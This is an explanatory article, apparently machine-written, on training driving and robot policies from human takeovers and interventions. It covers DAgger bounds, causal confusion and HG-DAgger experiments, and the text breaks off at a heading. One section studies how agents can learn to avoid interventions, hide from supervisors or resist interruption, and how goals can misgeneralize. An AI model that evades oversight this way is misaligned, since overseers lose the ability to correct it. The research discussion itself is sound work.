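# Driver takeovers and robot interventions as training data for correcting learned behavior

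## What a takeover or intervention records

Self-driving cars and many newer robots run on software that learned its behavior from examples. A person often supervises the machine and can override it, for example by braking the car or steering a robot arm by remote control. The machine's log of an override can include the situation, what the software was about to do, and what the person did instead. Developers train the software on these logs, hoping the next version will handle the same situation without help.

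### Policies, and how copying goes wrong

The learned part of such a car or robot is its policy, which maps what the machine senses to what it does next. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy that runs on production cars in Chinese cities. The policy takes in seven camera views and laser scans, proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and picks the one it scores highest. It repeats this ten times a second, so the car follows only the start of each path.

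Most such policies start with behavior cloning, which means training a policy by supervised learning to copy recorded human actions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is one recorded observation, $y_i$ is the expert driver's action at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the action the policy would take. $L$ measures the difference between the two actions. Training, during which the policy never drives, adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the average difference.

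Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few images from half a meter off center and few examples of getting back. A cloned policy that drifts a little soon encounters views that are rare in its training data, makes a larger error there, and drifts further. Yang and colleagues use this drift as an example, and it can end with the car off the road. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explained the general problem earlier, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One mistake can lead the learner to observations the expert never encountered, after which errors compound, and in the worst case their number grows with the square of the length of the run.

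Researchers call situations unlike those in the training data out-of-distribution. One remedy is to collect examples from situations that the policy's own actions lead to. On-policy data is data recorded while the policy being improved was in control, so a takeover log is on-policy until the person steps in. Training an already trained model further on such data is a form of post-training.

### One takeover from start to finish

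For each takeover in Ren and colleagues' logs, the car saves the 30 seconds before the intervention and the 30 seconds after, including the policy's plans. In one case, a sanitation worker entered the car's path. The policy's plan did not leave enough room, and the driver took over and went around to the left.

The early part of such a clip is mostly normal automated driving. Ren and colleagues treat everything up to six seconds before the takeover as normal. This part can be used to train the policy to keep driving the same way, but the driver's inaction is only weak evidence of approval, since the driver may be looking elsewhere.

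Then the problem develops. The plan passes too close to the worker, and the log now holds a valuable record of a situation in which this policy fails, along with the failing plan. It doesn't show the right plan, because nobody has yet driven differently. Research groups handle this gap in different ways. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, which uses robot arms, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) treat the moments before an intervention as low-quality data and reduce their influence on training. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes images and an instruction and outputs vehicle or robot actions. In simulation, they label the last second before a takeover with a warning in words, such as an instruction to stop to avoid a collision, and set no target for the driving action. Ren and colleagues go furthest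 and substitute another path when a separately trained scoring network rates it clearly above what the car did.

The driver then decides to take over. This decision marks where a person stopped trusting the policy, which no amount of ordinary driving would show. The signal is noisy because drivers sometimes take over when the plan was fine and sometimes take over late. Copying an unnecessary takeover discourages a sound maneuver, and copying a late one trains the policy to react late.

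A takeover log only approximates when the driver decided to act. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. When the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, so the error is small for most training purposes, but studies of reaction time need the timestamps of both the action and the switch-off.

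The corrective action, the swing to the left, is then recorded as pairs of observation and human action. Behavior cloning can use these pairs directly, and they come from the kind of situation missing from the original recordings. Their flaw is that danger often keeps growing after the person takes control. Wang and Zhou found this by measuring time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers the car was still closing in when the person took control, and in 78.5% of those the lowest time-to-collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average curve reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the person took control. A correction therefore typically starts in a situation that is already dangerous, and it shows the policy how to get out of such a situation but little about how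 to avoid it.

Ren and colleagues try to recover that second lesson by shifting the human maneuver 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. In the case of the sanitation worker, this produces an earlier swerve to the left. In two other cases, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths ran off the drivable area, so the method treats shifted paths only as candidates for the scoring network.

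An intervention ends when the person hands control back. In the test car in *HG-DAgger*, by Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, the human expert took control by turning the wheel, guided the car back to a safe position and returned control by pressing a button. Only the driving between those two actions became training data. The button press also indicates that the person now considered the situation safe for the policy.

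### Terms that come apart

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Any act by which a person overrides a running policy, in a car or a robot | An operator takes remote control of a robot arm that is about to miss its grip |
| Takeover | An intervention by a driver or safety operator in a vehicle | The driver grabs the wheel because of the sanitation worker |
| Disengagement | The end of automated driving, whether the person or the system caused it | The system switches itself off in heavy rain |
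| Correction | The actions the person performs after intervening, used as a training example | The recorded swing to the left |
| Shadow-mode disagreement | A mismatch between a person's driving and the output of software that runs without control | A person brakes for a ball in the road while the software plans to keep its speed |

These are easy to confuse because one event often produces several of them, but Wang and Zhou's recordings show that they can also occur separately. A driver who cancels the system with a button causes a disengagement without any pedal or steering input. Pressing the accelerator overrides some systems without switching them off. Many takeovers correct nothing, because the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light that the system could not handle. After Wang and Zhou removed such planned maneuvers and the unclear cases, 6,206 of the 16,446 clips remained.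 A developer who used all 16,446 as corrections would mostly be training the policy on takeovers that may not have corrected anything.

The term "shadow mode" is also used with the roles reversed. In Gao and colleagues' simulator, the learned model drives while an expert program monitors it and can take over.

### Who holds the gate, and what counts as a test

Control passes to the person in one of two ways. Under human-gated control, the person decides when to step in, as in Kelly and colleagues' car and Liu and colleagues' robot system. Under robot-gated control, the machine starts the handover, for instance by requesting help when several copies of its network output different actions. Human gating gives the person an uninterrupted stretch of control, which Kelly and colleagues expected to yield better examples. They also noted that it does not suit tasks where a person cannot quickly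 recognize danger and react. Robot gating spares the person from constant watching, but it depends on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty rising at the right moment.

Developers use open-loop or closed-loop tests to check whether retraining helped. An open-loop test replays a recording and measures how closely the policy's output matches what the expert did. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what it sees next, so its errors affect the situations it meets later. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes open-loop testing as requiring few resources and closed-loop testing as more faithful but confined to simulation for safety. The results can differ because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, an open-loop test scores the policy in the expert's situations, while a closed-loop test scores it in its own. Open-loop tests can therefore hide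 compounding error.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation across seven driving systems between distance from the recorded path and the closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and *DriveE2E* (2025) found that the system with the worst open-loop error also drove worst. Newer open-loop scores that check for collisions and progress correlate much more strongly with closed-loop driving scores (0.90 across eight systems), though they still rank some systems in the wrong order.

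*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives one reason why a policy that accurately predicts a driver's recorded actions can still drive badly. Suppose the camera image includes the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy can predict braking almost perfectly from that light, but on the road it will then brake only when the light is already on. The paper also cites a driving-game experiment in which a policy given the car's past motion matched held-out recordings better than one without it, yet needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove.

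*TakeAD* (2025) presents expert takeovers as a way to close this gap between open-loop training and closed-loop use. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a claim of improvement needs support from a closed-loop test.

### Why developers call this data targeted

Most driving is routine. In a set of expert city driving without takeovers, Ren and colleagues found that 48.5% was lane keeping and 33.7% was lane changes. *DriveE2E* describes most behavior in nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, as relatively straightforward. More driving of this kind adds little to a policy that can already keep its lane.

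Takeover logs contain a different mix of situations. In Ren and colleagues' raw logs, the main problems were navigation (35.8%), lane changes (33.5%) and obstacle avoidance (22.3%). Gao and colleagues plotted their takeover samples alongside their original training data and found that many fell outside it. Such a plot reduces many dimensions to two, so it illustrates the difference but does not measure it.

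The data is concentrated where the current policy fails, or at least where somebody thought it was failing. As the policy improves, interventions yield fewer examples. This happened in the last training round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, when the policy had become good enough that the expert intervened less. Failures that no one notices never enter the log.

Developers also avoid training on takeovers alone, because a policy can lose old skills while it learns new ones. Gao and colleagues drew a fifth of their training samples from takeovers and the rest from the original data.

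### When the policy has learned the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its training was meant to teach. This differs from a failure of competence, such as a car weaving or freezing in snow it has never seen. Suppose a policy is trained in traffic where the car ahead nearly always obeys the signals. "Follow the car ahead" and "obey the signals" then lead to the same driving, so the policy's behavior in training doesn't reveal which one it learned. If it learned to follow the car ahead and that car runs a red light, the policy will follow it through smoothly, at the right distance. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even when all the training feedback was correct. Their definition concerns only behavior and does not require the network to contain a goal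 in any deeper sense.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in a video game called CoinRun. In training, they rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran and jumped as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

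Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is the main reason to expect corrections on unfamiliar cases to help, because a few examples that distinguish the two goals can have more effect than many that don't.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a matching result for training without such examples. Training never reaches the best possible score exactly. If the situations that separate the goals make up a smaller share of training than the shortfall developers tolerate, a policy that gets every one of them wrong can still pass. For example, if one situation in 10,000 separates the goals and training stops within a thousandth of the best score, the policy that follows the car ahead is good enough. They proved only that training can produce such a policy.

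A takeover at that red light would supply the missing example without anyone having to think of it beforehand. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty with simply diversifying the training data is the need to anticipate every relevant kind of situation. But a takeover only helps if somebody is watching and brakes in time. A single correction is also consistent with several lessons, so the policy might learn to brake at that junction, or around that model of car.

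Letting a policy decide when it needs help is risky here, because it may competently pursue the wrong goal without registering any uncertainty. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. Help improved its results, but the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action.

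### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether corrections work outside such games. Mathematical results show what corrections can guarantee, given assumptions about the person who supplies them. Robot experiments can compare training methods on the same task and count successes on real hardware, but the tasks are narrow. Driving experiments are closer to the real problem, though most use simulators or reconstructed scenes. Car companies describe using the method at a scale no laboratory can match, but they choose what to publish. Studies of when people take over, and official counts of disengagements, show how the people overseeing the system behave, but are a poor measure of how often the policy errs. Accident statistics indicate how much driving it takes for a rare failure to appear once. Case reports can prove that a particular failure persisted despite the corrections,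 but a single case cannot show how common such failures are.

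## What theory says corrections can teach

The mathematical case for training a policy on situations its own actions lead to rests largely on DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. Training on takeovers is a relaxed form of DAgger that drops one of the method's requirements, which changes what anyone can prove about it.

### DAgger step by step

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action for any state, meaning the situation at one moment. It works in rounds:

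1. The expert performs the task. Developers record each state together with the expert's action and train a first policy on these pairs, as in behavior cloning.
2. The policy runs on its own and reaches whatever states its actions lead to.
3. The expert labels every one of those states with the action they would have taken there. The labels do not steer the run.
4. Developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
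5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, they keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In an optional variant, the expert also controls a random share of the steps in early rounds. The training data then contains fewer states that a weak first policy reaches but a better policy never would.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a floating track, where a badly steered kart falls off. With plain cloning, more laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap per round, about 1,000 labeled images, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because no recording began from that position. DAgger's policies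 got stuck in the same places at first, but the expert labeled those positions and the policies learned to get free.

### How fast errors add up

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run and $\pi^*$ the expert's policy. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose a cloned policy $\pi$ departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. Then

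$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square comes from multiplying two factors of $T$. At each of $T$ steps, the policy has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of making its first mistake. That mistake may take it into states that no recording covers, where $\varepsilon$ no longer bounds its error rate, and it may then go wrong at all the remaining steps, up to $T$ of them.

For DAgger the bound is

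$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from the $N$ rounds, and $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error any single policy could have reached on the states visited in all those rounds. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it, and the $O(1)$ term does not grow with $T$. Since $\varepsilon_N$ already includes errors made off the expert's path, each error adds at most $u$ instead of adding cost at every remaining step.

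If $T = 100$, the error rate is 0.01 in both formulas, and the cost is the number of mistakes (so $u = 1$), the bound for cloning is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$ extra mistakes, or one for every step of the run. The bound for DAgger is $100 \times 0.01 = 1$, plus the constant. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the first figure and doubles the second.

A bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps excludes nothing, so the contrast looks starker than it is. Ross and colleagues cite a worst-case example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last output. The expected number of mistakes is

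$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to about 29 for the same values. That is still far more than one.

The DAgger bound loses its advantage over cloning if a single wrong action can ruin the whole run, as on a cliff road, because $u$ then approaches $T$. The error rate $\varepsilon_N$ can also be higher than $\varepsilon$, because the policy has to handle unusual states as well as ordinary ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bound depends on how low an error the learner can achieve in the states it visits, and that it does not guarantee good performance from limited data.

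The training procedure must also be "no-regret", which means that its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property from a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. Deep networks do not have such a loss. The number of rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. Developers of driving policies therefore use DAgger's reasoning without its exact guarantee.

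### When a person labels only the takeovers

Takeover training drops the requirement in step 3. If a policy drives for 80 steps and a person then takes over for ten, DAgger would have a label for each of the 80 states the policy reached. The takeover log has only ten labels, and all but the first are for states that the person's driving led to. Without expert labels for the 80 states, nobody can calculate the policy's error rate there, so the bound no longer applies.

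*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a good reason for dropping the requirement. An expert who labels while the policy drives is working controls that have no effect on the car, and without feedback from the car, people respond late and then overcorrect. Taking over is more natural and requires less effort.

Spencer and colleagues also proved that a policy trained only on corrections can come close to the best possible imitation of the expert's recoveries, yet do arbitrarily badly at staying out of trouble. In their example, the policy starts by going either right, which leads to no trouble, or left, to a junction where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. A policy that always goes left and then copies the way out perfectly has zero training error, even though the expert has to intervene in every run.

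### How much interaction is worth

More recent theory has narrowed the gap between cloning and DAgger in some settings and widened it in others. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces part of the $T^2$ to how earlier researchers analyzed cloning. It studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. With this loss, the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert grows only in proportion to $T$ if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, one network handles all time steps, and that network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under these conditions, no interactive method can in general do better with the same number of complete runs labeled by the expert.

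Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, changed the measure of expert effort to the number of labeled states. In their method, the expert labels one randomly chosen state from each of the policy's runs. This provably beats cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from and such a label doesn't take much more effort than an ordinary recorded action. On several of four simulated control tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Takeover logs don't meet this proof's assumptions either, because the labeled states are the ones that alarmed somebody, not a random sample.

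Both results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy, but a driving policy often can't. The driver may have heard a siren that the car has no microphone to detect, or may have judged from a pedestrian's glance that she was about to cross. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied learners that are too limited to represent the expert. With interaction, such a learner only needs to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected future reward after each action. They proved that this is not enough in general without interaction. In their simulations, their interactive method had the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

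When actions are continuous, as steering and braking are, cloning errors can grow faster than $T^2$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the length of the run, and that no method can avoid this without interaction if the system may be unstable. It also shows that cloning avoids this exponential growth when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

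Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, also stress that it matters which states the recordings cover. They agree that an interactive expert is necessary when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and reaches states that the expert never visits. But they suspect that in many real problems the expert occasionally visits every relevant state, in which case old recordings and a good simulator would be enough. Expert drivers rarely leave the lane or nearly hit someone, so the case for interaction looks strong in driving, but the ratio of $T^2$ to $T$ is still a poor estimate of how much interaction will help.

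### Three readings of an intervention

Takeover logs lack most of DAgger's labels, but an intervention still supports three inferences: the person's correction was good, the state or action just before it was bad, and earlier behavior that the person didn't interrupt was acceptable. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues tested in a car, uses only the first inference, while Expert Intervention Learning uses all three.

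The method of Spencer and colleagues trains a function $Q(s,a)$ that scores action $a$ in state $s$. A high score is bad, and the policy always picks the action with the lowest score. They call $Q$ an action-value function, although it does not predict future costs as the value functions of reinforcement learning do. It only has to satisfy constraints that come from the log, where $B$ is a fixed threshold (zero in their tests):

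| Reading | Part of the log | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Silence meant approval | The policy's driving up to shortly before the intervention | $Q(s,a) \le B$ |
| The preceding state or action was bad | The last stretch before the intervention | $Q(s,a) > B$ |
| The correction was good | The person's driving | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

In the case of the sanitation worker, ordinary lane keeping half a minute earlier would have to score at or below zero, and driving on toward the worker in the last moments would have to score above zero. During the swerve, steering left would have to score lower than any alternative. Training adds a penalty for each broken constraint, proportional to the size of the violation. For example, if driving on toward the worker scores −0.3, the penalty is 0.3. A weight sets how much the third constraint counts relative to the first two.

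This repairs the counterexample, because going left at the start leads to a state where the expert intervenes and so now violates a constraint. Spencer and colleagues also proved that the first two readings can suffice on their own. Even an emergency stop with no demonstration of what to do instead provides enough information to learn how to avoid further stops, if the training procedure has the no-regret property.

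They tested Expert Intervention Learning on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short planned paths. In simulation, with a program as the expert, it did better than cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger both in a straight hallway and at a sharp corner. The results were more mixed with a real car and a human expert at the corner. Cloning still hit obstacles after 1,680 labeled steps. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 223 steps of human control out of 560, while Expert Intervention Learning needed 311 out of 1,120.

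The extra readings made the steering smoother. On a measure of how abruptly the steering changes, Expert Intervention Learning ended at 0.0135, close to the human's 0.0114, while HG-DAgger ended at 0.0217. The HG-DAgger car wove from side to side because abrupt recoveries made up most of its training data, though it kept slightly farther from obstacles (0.44 meters on average, against 0.40). The test covered only one corner and one expert, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the theory that copying recoveries mostly teaches a policy to recover.

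The method assumes that a person tolerates everything inside a "good enough" region and takes over as soon as the policy leaves it. If an inattentive driver fails to take over, training treats a dangerous moment as an approved one. The boundary between approved and bad driving is also a guess. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each intervention as bad, about three meters of travel, because their car planned that far ahead. In a production car, the right length would depend on speed, the driver's reaction time and the kind of error.

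In simulations, how well the policy learned depended heavily on the expert. An expert who stepped in at the slightest flaw kept the policy from reaching informative states, so training took more of the expert's time. An expert who hardly ever stepped in taught it almost nothing. In a third experiment, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking states. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first, then stopped improving at a limit set by this inconsistency. Takeovers from thousands of drivers with different tolerances are likely to raise the same problem.

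### Rules that fit the recordings equally well

A policy can learn the wrong rule even from a perfectly consistent expert. De Haan and colleagues use the term causal confusion for policies that mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In their driving example, the camera's view includes a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. The policy could learn to brake when a pedestrian is in the way, or to brake when the light is on. If the camera saves each frame just after the driver's foot has moved, every braking frame shows both a pedestrian and a lit light, and no other frame shows either. Both rules then fit the recording perfectly, and more of the same driving would not distinguish them.

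Only a state in which the two rules lead to different actions can show the policy that it should brake for pedestrians, not whenever the brake light is on. Here that state is a pedestrian ahead with the light still off. The expert's recordings never contain it, but the policy reaches it as soon as it meets a pedestrian on its own. Under DAgger, the expert labels the frame "brake". The label does not operate the brake, so the light stays off and the example fits only the correct rule.

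It is less clear what a policy learns from a takeover. The light comes on once the driver brakes, so the correction again consists of frames with a pedestrian and a lit light. A policy trained only on those frames could keep the wrong rule. The evidence against that rule is in the moments before the takeover, when the light was off and the policy kept driving. Training uses that evidence only if it treats the policy's action before the takeover as bad.

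De Haan and colleagues deliberately searched for separating states. They trained one network to act under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, by randomly hiding some inputs during training. Then they ran it and asked the expert about the states where these variants disagreed most. On two simple control tasks, this beat DAgger with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to do as well on one task and tens of thousands on the other. On Atari games, asking the expert did not work, and running the variants and comparing their scores worked better. The researchers had added a distraction to all these tasks, a display of the previous action, which makes them a favorable setting for the method.

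Researchers disagree about whether the problem is causal. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer and colleagues argue that nothing in the driving example is hidden from the learner, and that cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every kind of state. They attribute the problem to feedback, because a policy that relies on its own last action will keep braking once it has braked by mistake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the driver's braking and the brake light.

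The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about whether the policy can perceive what the driver reacted to. If it can, training on examples from the states it gets into should help. Spencer and colleagues accept that a policy that can't would perform poorly even with unlimited data. More takeovers for the same unseen hazard would then teach it little, and the car would need a better sensor.

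Goal misgeneralization has the same structure but is harder to catch. A car that has learned to brake only when its own brake light is on will fail the first time it needs to stop for a pedestrian, but one that has learned to follow the car ahead can drive well until that car runs a red light.

Even after a takeover at that light, the policy could still learn the rule "follow the car ahead, except at this junction". A correction eliminates only the rules that would have produced a different action from the driver's in the corrected state, and a large network can represent many of the rules that remain. The policy may therefore pass a replay of the same scene and still have the wrong goal everywhere else.

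In Langosco and colleagues' game, a few separating examples helped a lot, but the coin was placed at random, so the examples had little in common apart from the coin. Takeovers tend to repeat at the same junctions and in the same conditions, which makes it easier for the policy to learn a narrow exception for those cases. Corrections from many different places should therefore teach more than the same number from one place. A fair test of the retrained policy has to use red lights that were not in the corrections.

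A robot-gated method may never hand control to a human at such a light. ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* describes, does so when copies of the policy choose different actions or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low. If all the copies have learned to follow the car ahead, they will choose the same action, and the estimated chance of completing the trip may be high. De Haan and colleagues avoided this by deliberately making their variants differ, but that only helps if at least one of them has the right rule.

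### Why fewer interventions can mislead

The number of interventions can fall because a policy is behaving better, as developers often want to conclude, but it can also fall because the policy avoids hard situations, for example by taking a longer route without left turns across traffic. The person may also fail to intervene because they cannot see a failure. A robot arm may crack a box on the side that faces away from the camera, or a car may pass too close to a cyclist in the driver's blind spot.

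None of this requires anything like intent. A team that trains ten versions and ships the one with the fewest interventions selects for all three kinds of policy at once, even though copying corrections does not in itself reward a policy for receiving few of them. Expert Intervention Learning builds this pressure into training, since its stated aim is a policy good enough that the expert need not step in. Any failure the expert misses is logged as approved. RLIF, a method for robots, goes further by using the intervention itself as a negative reward.

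*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to keep human interruptions from changing what an agent learns in reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error to collect reward. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor work more important and the person only meant to keep it dry.

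They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms already qualify. Q-learning estimates the worth of an action as

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. In reinforcement learning, a high $Q$ is good. The formula uses the best action available in the next state, whatever actually happens there. A closely related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If a person forces an action worth 0 when the best one is worth 1, Q-learning still counts 1, while Sarsa counts 0 and gradually learns to avoid the place. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. Their proofs require that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, so the interruptions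 cannot be certain from the start.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalized the result to other kinds of override. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce reward. An agent trained this way may move to states where overrides constrain it less, for instance by hiding from its supervisor, or it may choose actions that do not trigger them. Algorithms that leave the overrides out of their estimates have no such incentive. For the same reason, they also fail to learn to avoid damage to the agent's own motors.

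Takeover training cannot simply adopt Orseau and Armstrong's solution, in which the agent ignores interruptions when it learns. They assume that the designers have already written down the right reward, so the agent doesn't need to learn anything from an interruption. Developers of driving policies have no such reward, and they collect takeovers because takeovers show what people want.

Developers can still use an intervention as evidence about one state and one action without training or selecting policies to minimize the total number of interventions. They then need another way to judge whether the policy has improved. One option is to have people review randomly chosen drives in which nobody intervened, because any avoided situations or unseen failures would be in those drives.

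## Robot experiments that imitate human corrections

Robot researchers can judge a retrained policy by letting it attempt the task alone many times and recording how often it succeeds, instead of counting interventions. By that measure, copying human corrections has improved policies on a wide range of laboratory tasks. The methods differ mainly in which parts of the log they copy and in who decides when a person steps in. Most date from 2018 to 2023, but current robot systems still use the oldest of them, HG-DAgger.

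### Copying only the corrections

In the variant of DAgger where the expert shares control, the car executes either the expert's action or the policy's, chosen at each step by a weighted coin toss. Kelly and colleagues argue that this makes the car seem slow to respond to the person steering. People then change how they drive, and their actions become worse training examples.

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), from 2018, has no coin toss, because the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control. The new data from round $i$ is

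$$D_i = \{(o_t,\ a^H_t) : g_t = 1\}$$

where $o_t$ is what the policy senses, $a^H_t$ is the human's action, and $g_t$ equals 1 while the human has control. The rounds otherwise work as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 meters apart. The test car was real, but the stationary cars existed only in a simulation that the human expert could see. The policy's input was seven numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the next stationary car in each lane. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labeled moments, and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds.

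On five obstacle layouts, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving for firm statistical conclusions. In simulation, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the coin toss gave the policy control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had begun to degrade the expert's labels.

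Their policy was an ensemble, meaning several networks trained for the same job. The networks tend to give different outputs where training data is sparse, and Kelly and colleagues turned this spread into a measure they call doubt:

$$d(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

$C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, and its diagonal holds the variance of each output. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, doubt is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$.

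The system uses the expert's takeovers to set a threshold for acceptable doubt. It logs the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these entries, which came from policies close to the final one. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the finished policy from similar positions with doubt above or below the threshold. The car had 7.5 collisions per kilometer when it started above the threshold and 0.6 when it started below it. The researchers used doubt only to assess the finished policy, but suggested that a car could later use it to switch to a more cautious controller.

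### Keeping the robot's own actions

HG-DAgger discards all the actions the policy took itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that a policy retrained without these actions can behave quite differently from its predecessor and fail in new places. They also note that robot tasks have bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where a small error ruins the attempt. People tend to intervene just before a bottleneck and return control just after it, so the timing of interventions shows which actions matter most.

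Intervention Weighted Regression keeps both human corrections and other data, and each makes up half of every training batch. If a log contains 1,000 steps of correction and 9,000 steps of the robot's own actions, each correction step counts nine times as much as each robot step.

The researchers tested their method on two simulated tasks because the pandemic kept them away from their robot arms. In one, the arm picks up a rod and threads it through a ring. In the other, it puts a pod into a coffee machine and closes the lid. Operators watched by video and steered the arm by moving a smartphone. Each operator began with 30 complete demonstrations and then supplied three rounds of corrections. For comparison, the researchers also collected additional complete demonstrations containing the same number of human actions as the corrections.

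| Training data and method | Threading (1 operator) | Coffee machine (3 operators) |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Both kinds of data, no rebalancing | 74.7% | not tested |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did about as well as extra demonstrations, so collecting corrections instead of demonstrations gained little by itself. The gain came from how the logs were used in training. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied their method to the logs from the HG-DAgger rounds, it reached 87.3% success on threading and 85.6% on coffee making. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best saved version of each policy, chosen by the same success rate.

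To test whether multiple rounds matter, one operator also collected all the corrections in a single large round, all on the first policy. The result was about the same for threading but about 7% lower for coffee making, which has more bottlenecks. This fits DAgger's reasoning that a new policy makes new mistakes, which need their own examples.

### Four kinds of data with different weights

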